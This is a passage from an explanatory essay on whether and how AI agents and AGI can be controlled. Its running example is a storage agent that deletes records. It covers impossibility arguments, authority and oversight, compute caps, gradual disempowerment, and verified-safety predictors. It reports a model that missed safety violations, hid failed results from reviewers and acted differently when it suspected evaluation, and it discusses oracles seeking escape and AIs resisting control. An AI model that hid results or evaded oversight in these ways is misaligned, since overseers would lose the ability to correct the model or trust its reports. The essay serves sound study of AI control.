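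That trend would make the tracing condition harder to satisfy. An engineer who designed a system is usually well placed to understand it, but one who only supervised the AI that designed it may not be. If another AI designed that AI, there may be nobody who meets the condition. A court could still hold the company liable, but its liability would no longer indicate that someone there understood the system.

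The company might ask another AI to help supervise. The institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Faisal reports on, gives some reason for caution. When the model reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see a chain of thought (a model's written reasoning). It also hid failed results from reviewers. In 85% of runs it suspected that someone was examining it, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

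All this limits what the authority view can achieve alone. A legislature can require that someone be in charge of a system and have a means to stop it, but engineers have to make the means work. If they can't, legal authority mostly determines who takes the blame. Defenders of the view can reply that the law can forbid a company to give an agent certain powers until the company shows that it can control their use. Neither the accord nor Article 14 clearly goes that far for an agent like the one in the storage case.

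### Who should hold the authority

The governments disagree about who should be in charge. The accord mostly leaves companies to govern themselves, whereas Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI's future. In a September social media post reported by ABC News, Trump dismissed the need for guardrails other than a strong and smart president.

Having the wrong person in control can be worse than having nobody. Suppose the manager has been hiding fraud and orders the agent to delete the old database before the tax inspectors arrive. An employee might refuse or warn the inspectors. An agent that always obeyed authorised people would delete the database, and by most of the definitions of controllability it would be working perfectly.

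The same problem exists on a national scale. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group in a government or company might seize power without those people. Better technical control would help such a group, because the systems would do exactly what it told them to do.

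One reply is to divide the authority. The storage company could require the head of finance to approve any deletion of financial records, as the AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match. This slows decisions, and in an emergency the delay could do harm. But stopping an agent and authorising it are different powers, so the company could let any of several people stop it while requiring two to approve an irreversible action. Some stops would be needless or badly timed, such as one halfway through a migration. That seems acceptable for a storage agent, but less clearly so for a system that runs a power grid, where stopping may itself be dangerous.

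Others would have the AI system refuse. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. This restores some of the protection that a reluctant employee provides. It also leaves the people in charge without complete authority, and a model that misjudges what is legitimate will refuse orders it should have followed. The danger is smaller if the model only declines to act and does not resist, because people can then do the work another way or switch the model off.

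Someone who thinks control is legal authority can accept both measures. The manager never had the authority to order the destruction of evidence, so refusing that order doesn't undermine the manager's authority. Relying on legal authority works well when courts are independent and can learn what happened. It offers much less protection if the people misusing the system also control the courts. In that case, refusals by employees, other institutions and perhaps the AI systems themselves would matter more than the statute.

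### Whether control is good at all

So far the dispute has been about who should control AI. The philosopher Sven Nyholm asked in 2022 whether complete control over it would always be good. As Chin and colleagues summarise his argument, control can be direct or indirect, and more or less robust, and its value depends on what someone controls. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people often isn't, and slavery is the extreme case. Nyholm concludes that wanting complete control over a robot becomes more troubling the more the robot resembles a person, at least because of what it symbolises. If an AI system is more like an extension of its user, controlling it may be closer to self-control.

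Vacek replied in 2023 that people should aim for considerable control rather than complete control. He also doubted that control over another person is wrong by default. Where one party has to answer for what another does, as parents often do for children and employers for employees, a good deal of control can be acceptable or even desirable. This fits well with the authority view, which ties the right to control a system to responsibility for what the system does. But Vacek's reply depends on the limits to control in these examples. Children grow up and employees can resign, while an AI system has no comparable way out.

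Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to *Catholic World News*. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. If the storage agent were a legal person with no money, a company might try to make it liable for the lost records. The worry about personhood is realistic, since Air Canada tried something similar with its chatbot.

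However, the law can protect a being without making it responsible for anything. Many countries forbid cruelty to dogs and still hold the owner liable when a dog bites someone. If AI systems turned out to have interests that matter morally, a legislature could protect those interests and still hold the company responsible for the deletion.

The kind of control would matter too. Stopping the storage agent from deleting finance's records is similar to the limits people accept on what they may do to one another's property. Training an agent so that it never minds being stopped or changed goes much deeper, and would be harder to justify if the agent had interests of its own. Concern for AI systems might therefore favour checking their actions over shaping their motives. But checks alone are least reliable for very capable systems, which may also be the ones whose moral standing is hardest to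 dismiss.

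## The view that AGI cannot be controlled

If nobody could control an AGI, shaping its motives, checking its actions and putting people legally in charge of it would be largely futile. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) criticizes safety researchers for assuming that the control problem can be solved when nobody has shown that it can. He sets out to prove that it cannot be solved, a much stronger claim than that nobody has found a solution yet. Some arguments for this view apply to any computer program, some to AGI, and some only to superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any person.

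### An order that nothing can obey

Yampolskiy's own proof concerns explicit control, under which a system takes orders almost literally. If someone gives the system the order "Disobey!", it can obey only by disobeying, so whatever it does, it fails to follow an explicit order. He compares this to the sentence "This sentence is false" and to Gödel's use of a self-referring statement to show that some mathematical statements have no proof.

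The contradiction is in the order, though. If F means that someone follows the order, the order requires

F ⇔ ¬F

and no action by anyone could make that true. A soldier or a well-trained dog would fail the same test. Yampolskiy distinguishes his order from one like "draw a four-sided triangle", which a system merely can't fulfil. The distinction doesn't help him much, because in both cases the person giving the order hasn't described any result that the system could have delivered. By the definition of Chin and colleagues, people lose control only when they can't achieve plausible goals.

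The paradox does show that "obey every order" is an incomplete specification. But an agent told "Disobey!" could stop and ask what the person wants, as it should when two managers give it contradictory orders.

The rest of the argument is less formal. Yampolskiy's case against delegated control addresses a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI carry out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that those improved people would be a different group from present humanity, and that they would be the ones in control. He treats the two intermediate kinds of control as compromises that guarantee neither control nor safety. This seems to give no support for the claim that nothing between the extremes can work, as a commenter on von Wendt and Ellen's summary of the paper objected.

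Yampolskiy's formal claim is only that people can't have both control and safety with 100% certainty. He accepts that they might find a balance at which a system is very beneficial and presents limited risk, but he thinks this isn't enough when the possible harm is human extinction. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* also argues that complete control is impossible. It defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, a standard that nobody's control over an employee meets either.

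How far certainty matters depends on the period in question. Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, takes "long term" to mean forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice. If the chance of catastrophe were p every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, this is about 1% over ten years and 63% over a thousand, and it approaches certainty as the period grows. But if people learned from experience and halved the yearly risk each year, the total would stay below 0.2% however long they waited. Both cases are consistent with a proof that the risk is never zero, so we can't use the proof to predict which one will happen.

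### What no program can decide

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), a preprint of a paper published in a journal in 2021, presents a theorem that builds on the halting problem. The problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. If one could, someone could write a second program that runs the first on its own code to predict whether it will stop, then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

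Alfonseca and colleagues then imagine a function Harm(R, D), which decides whether running program R on data D will harm people. They show that it can't exist:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect the world, and then does something harmful.
3. If T never stops, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step. If T stops, HaltHarm does the harm.
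4. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T stops on I.

A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This proof does not depend on intelligence. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. It ran for a million steps, past the number two million, without a violation, but that doesn't show what it would do later. If the storage agent submitted such a script with a deletion at the end, no amount of testing could prove it safe.

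But the theorem only rules out a checker that is right about every program, so a checker can still be right about many of them. Yampolskiy says that people can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use phones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but computability theory doesn't settle whether it would be.

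The theorem also depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". Without that second requirement, the impossibility result no longer holds. A check that may block whatever it can't verify doesn't have to solve the halting problem, though at worst it blocks everything.

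Pérez-Acle works out what such a gatekeeper can achieve. Let P be the set of all safe programs, O the safe programs that it is obliged to allow, and A the programs that it does allow. It does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet this condition exactly when some suitable set A is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a program belongs to it. No suitable set is decidable if the gatekeeper must allow every safe program, but the task is easy if it only has to allow programs that follow a simple template. Some operating systems already work this way, admitting additions to their core only when a verifier can prove them safe.

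An action check can also avoid the problem because it doesn't need to predict anything. It can let the Goldbach script run and block the deletion if the script attempts it. But this works only for operations that someone can specify in advance, whereas the function Harm was supposed to detect any harm to people.

### What refusal costs

A gatekeeper that refuses every program it can't verify will always refuse some safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that if a gatekeeper's rulebook never approves an unsafe program, it also fails to approve some safe program of about the rulebook's own length. The proof constructs a program that would act unsafely only if the rulebook approved it. A rulebook that never approves unsafe programs can't approve this one, so the program is safe but remains unapproved. Adding a rule for this case produces a new rulebook, which fails to approve a different safe program.

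A time limit makes the question decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until time is up. But a gatekeeper that is always right can't, in the worst case, be much faster than that. It also needs at least roughly as much memory as the programs it judges. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting regress, in which verifying one computer takes a much bigger one, which would need a still bigger one to verify it.

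These results are worst cases. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs in the longest group, but watching for 128 steps missed none. Crude rules about a program's form did much worse because they rejected many safe models. For small models with three possible states, a rule that banned any mention of the forbidden operation admitted only 71.9% of the safe ones, and with five states it admitted 47.3%.

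The difficulty is therefore rare among random programs but certain for programs designed to defeat the checker. An AGI's programs would not be random, but they might not be designed to defeat the checker either. How often the theorem matters in practice thus depends partly on the AGI's goals, even though the theorem was supposed to make those goals irrelevant.

Melo and colleagues look at outputs instead of programs. If a model always produces an answer in finite time, a filter can substitute a harmless answer for any that a judge rejects, so the filtered model always satisfies the judge. An agent's harness runs the model in a loop, which can break the guarantee because the judge evaluates single outputs and the loop may never end. A fixed limit on the number of steps makes the whole run checkable again, but someone still has to write a judge that captures what people value.

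Using a clever AI as the judge doesn't remove the limit. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that if a well-behaved system is accurate and trusted when verifying whether programs enter harmful states, it can't be a human-level reasoner. This result again restricts what a judge can do, but it doesn't show that judging is useless.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted programs because people would want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and such problems seem too open-ended for formal verification. This argument is about usefulness rather than computability. An AI system could design a vaccine for people to test without permission to run arbitrary programs, but people would then have to judge the design, and they might not be able to.

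### Whether the less capable can govern the more capable

Ashby's law of requisite variety makes this worry more exact. As *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) states it, complete control of a system E by a regulator R requires

V(R) ≥ V(E)

where V, the variety, is the logarithm of the number of states that one can tell apart. Suppose the storage agent could do any of 1,024 things, the manager has four possible responses, and different actions always lead to different results when the manager responds in the same way. The agent's variety is 10 bits and the manager's is 2. The manager can then narrow the possible results to 2⁸, or 256, but no further. An AGI might have far more strategies than people have responses, and a superintelligence more again.

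This view's weak point is its assumption that different actions lead to different results. A tiger can move in countless ways, but none of them will get it out of a locked cage. Similarly, if a check blocks deletions, a thousand different attempts to delete a file will all fail. A less capable controller can therefore govern a more capable system by restricting what the system can bring about, as long as the restriction holds. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) adds that the controller has to cover only the behaviour the system actually shows, which is bounded.

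This reply works well for the storage agent, which could work from a list of twenty duplicate files. It works less well for an AGI that designs drugs, because every proposal would be new and even a one-page message can take more forms than anyone could prepare for. Restricting the AGI to answering yes or no would reduce its variety to one bit, but it would also remove most of the AGI's value.

People can also increase their own variety by using machines. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which is about AI agents in business, reports a proposal that machines absorb the variety while people set the boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences. It also raises the old question of who governs the governor. If a machine that checks another system has to be nearly as capable as that system, people need a way to control the checking machine too.

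In some experiments, a weaker model's labels bring out good performance in a stronger model. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework* describes this as teaching rather than guarding, which would make the results consistent with Ashby even though they might seem to contradict him. The weaker model supplies a training signal but doesn't cover everything the stronger model might later do.

Yampolskiy relies on a related theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Von Wendt and Ellen add in their summary that people can't model a superintelligence. But people may not need to model all of it. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* points out that a controller can learn enough from a system's inputs and outputs without understanding its internal structure, if the tests reveal the relevant differences. That condition would fail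 if the system recognised the tests and behaved differently during them.

Another of Ashby's points, which Yampolskiy quotes, seems more troubling. A thermostat responds to errors in temperature, so the better it works, the less information it receives, and it can never be perfect. Small errors in room temperature hardly matter. But with an AGI that could do irreversible damage, people can't count on learning from errors, because they might not recover from the first serious one.

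Ashby saw his law as useful as well as depressing. He compared it to the conservation of energy, which ruled out perpetual motion and then proved valuable to engineers.

### Aguirre's slow chief executive

Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, argues that superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it to whoever built it. He uses "meaningful human control" for something closer to command than to the philosophers' tracking and tracing. It requires five properties:

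- **Comprehensibility:** people can understand the system.
- **Goal modification:** they can change what it pursues.
- **Behavioural boundaries:** they can set limits on what it does.
- **Decision override:** they can reverse its decisions.
- **Emergency shutdown:** they can stop it.

The storage company could secure the last three with fairly ordinary software. Aguirre gives three arguments that this level of control is "essentially unattainable" for superintelligence.

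He argues that control is adversarial, and that people in conflict with a faster and more capable strategist would lose whatever restraints they started with. This assumes that the system has something to gain by resisting, which Thorstad and others dispute. If it doesn't resist, people's control may depend on its motives. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) suggests that a superintelligence might accept constraints because people had aligned it, or because it concluded that keeping their trust was worthwhile. In either case, the constraints would last only as long as the system kept accepting them.

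Aguirre's next argument applies even to a perfectly aligned system. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of a rapidly growing company, so the company does nearly a year's work in what feels to the executive like a week. By the time the executive has read and answered a report, the staff have moved on to other problems.

The chief executive could still keep some control by having software enforce a spending limit at the company's own speed and by requiring approval for the largest decisions. But an hour's thought would hold the company up for 50 hours, so only a few decisions could wait, and the chief executive might not understand those. Clark describes the extreme case as a veto that people formally keep but can never use effectively. The argument applies even without superintelligence, because an AGI no cleverer than a good employee could create much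 the same problem if it worked fast enough or ran in enough copies.

Aguirre's remaining argument is that competition pushes developers to hurry and customers to delegate, so a company that waits 50 hours for approval may lose business to one that doesn't. He adds that systems might spread on their own. This may be his most realistic argument, but it predicts that people won't accept the drawbacks of control rather than showing that control is impossible. Current trends give it some support. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the researchers had expected.

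Aguirre's conclusion applies to the path developers are now following. He allows that they might achieve controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems, with extreme care and gradual increases in capability, but they would have to reverse their current priorities almost completely.

Aguirre's argument is also mainly about superintelligence. He argues that it is urgent for AGI too, because AGI would lead to superintelligence much faster than people commonly assume, since even modestly superhuman systems would have several ways to improve themselves. If he is wrong about the speed, people might have years to learn how to manage systems roughly as capable as humans.

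In Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, an overview of an earlier essay, Aguirre defines full AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He asks how anyone could control a superhuman version they couldn't understand or predict. People do control some machines they can't predict, such as chess programs that play far better than their owners, but these programs have no goals outside the game and no means of pursuing them. The example therefore supports his preference for powerful tools that don't combine all three properties.

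### Losing control without a rebellion

People might also lose control of AI systems that never resist them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over these roles, institutions could keep running with less reason to respond to people's wishes. Voting and consumer choice would also count for less as people's share of income and influence fell. These losses could reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer needed many workers used their wealth to shape the law.

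Suppose the storage company's agent does its job well, and the company hands over invoicing, then payroll, then the tax return. Each decision saves money. After five years the finance staff have left, and nobody at the company knows how the accounts work. The stop button still works, but if the company pressed it, nobody would get paid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this situation, in which an organisation keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services without it.

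The worry is old. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who suggested that human governments might survive only as ceremonial figureheads, as many monarchies did. *Cognitive Comparability* predicts a similar outcome if a government adds a superintelligent tier, because more and more decisions would be passed to the tier with better results.

Unlike the argument from a superior strategist, this argument applies to AGI and perhaps to less capable systems. An agent only has to be good and cheap enough that employing a person looks wasteful. Aligning each agent with its user might not help, because people as a whole could lose influence even if every agent did what its user wanted.

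One objection is that people can have power without working. Pensioners vote and shareholders receive dividends, and governments could tax AI companies to support everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these protections developed in societies that still depended on human labour, and that governments might not maintain them without that dependence. Every society so far has depended on human labour, so it is hard to say how strong this answer is.

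The objection does show that gradual loss is avoidable in principle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures, which don't require a person to approve every action. The storage company could switch its agents off for one day each quarter and have its staff do the accounts. It would have to keep enough trained people, and a competitor that skipped the exercise would have lower costs. A law requiring every company to do the exercise would remove most of that advantage, at least within one country.

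## The view that advanced systems should predict, or act only within proven bounds

The storage company only needed a reliable answer about whether anyone used the old database, and an employee could have done the deleting. Some researchers would take the same approach to AGI. If a system that is general, highly capable and autonomous is too hard to control, as the impossibility arguments suggest, developers can leave out one of those properties. Where people still want a system to act, they can first require proof that the risk is acceptably low.

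These approaches have an advantage over training an agent to accept correction or putting checks around it. A system with no aims has nothing to gain from getting past a check, so greater intelligence wouldn't make it try harder to do so. A proof covers cases that no tester thought of, if its assumptions hold.

### Tools and oracles

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build advanced AI as a tool. His example was a map service, which finds and displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. A similar idea is the oracle, a system that people restrict to answering questions.

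Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle wants to escape and at least one available answer would eventually lead to its release. One of their two designs lets it choose only from a limited set of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. The storage company's set might be "keep", "delete" and "ask finance". The oracle couldn't write the manager a persuasive message, but it could still give bad advice, and it couldn't explain why finance might object.

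### Aguirre's limits

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to steer developers towards tools. He would block systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and allow powerful systems that lack one of the three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A passive system that answers questions can be general and intelligent without acting on its own. The storage agent is autonomous and fairly general but no more intelligent than a competent employee, so it would probably be allowed too, under rules that match its risks.

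For superintelligence he proposes an outright prohibition, based on computing power because people can count it. He measures it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. There would be two hard caps:

- 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computation that goes into a model's output, including its training
- 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the speed at which a system runs

Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Aguirre roughly estimates that reaching the reporting speed takes about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so the speed cap would correspond to about 100,000.

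He thinks governments could enforce this because so few companies make the hardware. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. The chips could carry security features like those that lock a stolen phone. A chip might connect only to others on an approved list, or stop working unless a regulator renewed its licence, so the regulator could switch off a model by letting the licences lapse.

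Full AGI is harder to define than a number of operations, so Aguirre would regulate it first through liability. Developers of a system with all three properties would have to pay for the harm it did even if nobody could prove they were at fault, and some executives could face criminal charges. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim a "safe harbour" from these rules by making a case that their system was safe. Licensing would follow, and developers would have to provide quantitative guarantees of safety and controllability before building the most capable systems.

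The caps are the clearest part of the plan, but they limit computation rather than risk itself. Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and accepts that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent a disruptive AGI. The cap would also have to keep falling, because as algorithms became more efficient, a fixed cap would soon permit the systems he wants to exclude. He cites an estimate that image recognition has needed 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance. At that rate, a task that takes 10²⁷ operations now would take 10²⁶ in two and a half years and 10²⁵ in five.

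### A predictor with no goals of its own

A law against autonomous AGI would be easier to accept if people could get most of the benefits another way. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, has proposed a system called Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (what a system is able to do in the world) and goal-directedness (whether it prefers some outcomes to others). They argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities.

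It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the available data. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. It doesn't pick the best theory and ignore the rest. It averages over the theories, giving each theory τ a weight that depends on the data D:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

P(τ) is the theory's prior probability, which is higher for simpler theories, and P(D | τ) is the probability the theory assigned to the observed data. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, the system reports a risk instead of arbitrarily relying on the other theory.

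Ordinary language models learn largely by continuing text that people wrote, and Bengio and colleagues worry that the models pick up human aims along with human knowledge. Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence only that someone wrote it. When the storage agent reported that nobody used the old database, the manager took the report as fact. Scientist AI would instead look for whatever best explains the report. The database might be idle, or the agent might have checked only the date of the last change.

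Scientist AI is supposed to lack goals because of how it is trained. Developers often train agents by rewarding them for the results of their actions. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of data, and nothing that happened after someone read its answers would affect its score. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder for a plan to develop across questions.

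A prediction can still change what it predicts. If the system predicts that nobody will open an old database next year, the company deletes it and nobody opens it. If it predicts that finance will open the database, the company keeps it and finance does. Either prediction would come true, so a predictor with a hidden preference could choose between them. Bengio and colleagues would ask the system what would happen if its answer had no influence on the world. This removes the choice, and it is also what the company wanted to know.

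Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They consider harms that need many coordinated errors, or very large ones, such as a predictor's assuring people again and again that the steps of a harmful plan are safe. Their main theorem has the form

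Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The inequality is simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because errors rarely line up in the way serious harm would require. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the consequences that distinguish a dangerous predictor from a safe one. Both reasons are sensible, but neither is a measurement of R or C. The argument also leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data, and the storage company lost its records through an honest mistake.

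### Refusing on the worst plausible hypothesis

A company could also use an honest predictor to check an agent's actions. When the agent proposed a deletion, for example, the predictor would estimate the risk of harm, and ordinary software would block the deletion if the risk was too high. Unlike a rule-based check, this doesn't require anyone to list the forbidden actions in advance.

The predictor may not know which of its theories is true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare it to a committee in which one member has the right theory but nobody knows which. A vote could go against that member. It is safer to adopt the most pessimistic estimate on the committee, after dismissing members whose theories the evidence has made implausible. The check then refuses an action a if

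max P(harm | a, τ, D) > c, over all τ in T

Here c is the highest acceptable risk and T is the set of plausible theories. To find T, the check ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

Suppose there are three hypotheses about the old database:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Risk of harm from deletion |
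|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 96% | 1% |
| Finance reads it every quarter | 3.5% | 90% |
| The customer website depends on it | 0.5% | 100% |

Let α be 0.02 and c be 5%. The first hypothesis stays in T. So does the second, because 3.5% is more than 0.02 × 99.5%, or about 2%. The third drops out because 0.5% is less than 0.02 × 100%. The highest remaining risk is 90%, so the check refuses the deletion. A check that averaged over all three hypotheses would find a risk of

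0.96 × 1% + 0.035 × 90% + 0.005 × 100% ≈ 4.6%

and let the deletion through.

New evidence can change the decision. Suppose the server's records show no visits for 400 days, which had only a 2% chance under each of the last two hypotheses but was certain under the first. The probability of the finance hypothesis then falls to about 0.07%, and it drops out of T. Only the first hypothesis remains, with a risk of 1%, so the check allows the deletion.

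Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the check's estimate, as long as

α < δ × P(τ*)

where P(τ*) is the prior probability of the true theory. Nobody knows this number, and it matters a lot. If the finance hypothesis is true and started at 10%, an α of 0.02 gives a guarantee of slightly less than 80%. For 99%, α would have to be below 0.001, which would bring the website hypothesis back into T. A stronger guarantee means taking less likely dangers seriously, and some of those will be imaginary.

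This happened in their experiment with a simulated gambling machine, which had ten levers and exploded if a payout was too high. With a very small α, the check prevented most explosions but refused almost every lever. With α near 1, it rarely refused and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than a check that simply averaged over the theories. The cautious check is supported by a theorem, but on this evidence it isn't clearly better.

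### A model, a specification and a proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a broader family of methods that includes checks of this kind. Like Anderson on computer security, they start from the limits of testing. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% with better theory.

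A guaranteed safe AI system, in their sense, comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** shows, in a form that others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

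The guarantee may be a proof that covers every possible input, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that gets more accurate with more computation.

The storage company's specification might be that the chance of losing a legally required record must not exceed one in a million per year. Its world model might say that each backup fails with a probability of one in a thousand per year, independently of the others. The verifier could then show that an agent meets the specification if it deletes only records that have two backups, since

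1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The company's technicians can check this calculation, but they can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally decide that through collective deliberation.

### Where the projects stand in 2026

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps lead, is developing Scientist AI. The paper with the C × R theorem is LawZero's safety case for the predictor. LawZero's accompanying statement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the paper a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The paper sets requirements for the software that would separate claims from facts, but it doesn't supply that software. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. The 2025 plan is to adapt existing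 language models as guardrails until the full system exists, even though those models learned by imitating people.

The British government's research funding agency, ARIA, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple started. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". It has since changed direction. ARIA (2025) explained in a November interview that it had dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because its staff now expected many of the capabilities they needed to arrive soon without the agency's help.

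In May 2026 Ammann, the new programme director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme was therefore concentrating on making society more resilient. It had also redirected the £18 million set aside for the machine-learning research to tools that help AI agents produce formally verified software and other artefacts. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code in millions of Android devices. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

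The new aim is useful and probably more achievable, but it is different. A proof that software is secure holds no matter who wrote it, so the company could safely use verified backup software from an AI it didn't trust. But the proof wouldn't show what else that AI might do.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Someone could turn a predictor such as Scientist AI into an agent by using much the same kind of loop that runs the storage agent. The loop would query the predictor for the step that would best serve a goal, carry out that step and report the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2025 paper, and Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

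One reply is that such an agent would still be better than the usual kind, because its goal would be in code that people could read and another copy of the predictor could check each step. That helps against hidden goals, but less against a badly chosen goal, such as cutting the storage bill at any cost. It also doesn't help if someone obtains the model and leaves out the check. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that technical measures need support from law and international treaties.

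They also consider whether the predictor could develop a goal that nobody gave it. The prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable. Any computation used for long-term scheming would also make its predictions worse. But ten bits is a small penalty if the theory also explains the data better. They agree that the problem needs more research.

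### Defining harm and modelling the world

The gambling machine's designers knew exactly what counted as harm, but in most of life people don't. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally. Suppose the storage agent moves the tax records to a slower server and finance files its return a day late. It is unclear whether the agent has done harm, since the tax office might charge a penalty or might not notice.

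Bengio and colleagues propose that the system consider several interpretations of a safety rule and reject any action that is dangerous under a sufficiently plausible one. This seems right for irreversible actions, but it may block too many ordinary ones, since nearly everything a company does is bad for somebody under some interpretation. The 2024 paper lists excessive caution among its unsolved problems, along with how to turn a rule in plain language into something a machine can calculate with.

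It also addresses a subtler version of the problem. Suppose the company counts a deletion as harmful when someone files a complaint. "Harm" and "recorded harm" then look the same in the data until a complaint goes missing. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, the check would very probably keep both interpretations in T until that first happens. If the true interpretation treats interference with the records as a harm, the system could avoid interfering even once.

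A guarantee also depends on the world model. The company's calculation was correct, but if both backups are in the same building, one fire can destroy them together. The verifier wouldn't detect this, because the mistake is in the assumption that the backups fail independently. The harm bound has the same weakness, since it requires the true theory to be among those the predictor considers.

Defenders of these methods reply that the people building a model can deliberately overstate the dangers, for example by assuming that backups in the same city always fail together. Ammann also wants software that compares incoming observations with the model while the system runs. If an unlisted program started reading the old database, the company could suspend deletions until someone found out why. She adds that as machines take over the proofs, people need to concentrate on auditing the specifications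 and assumptions.

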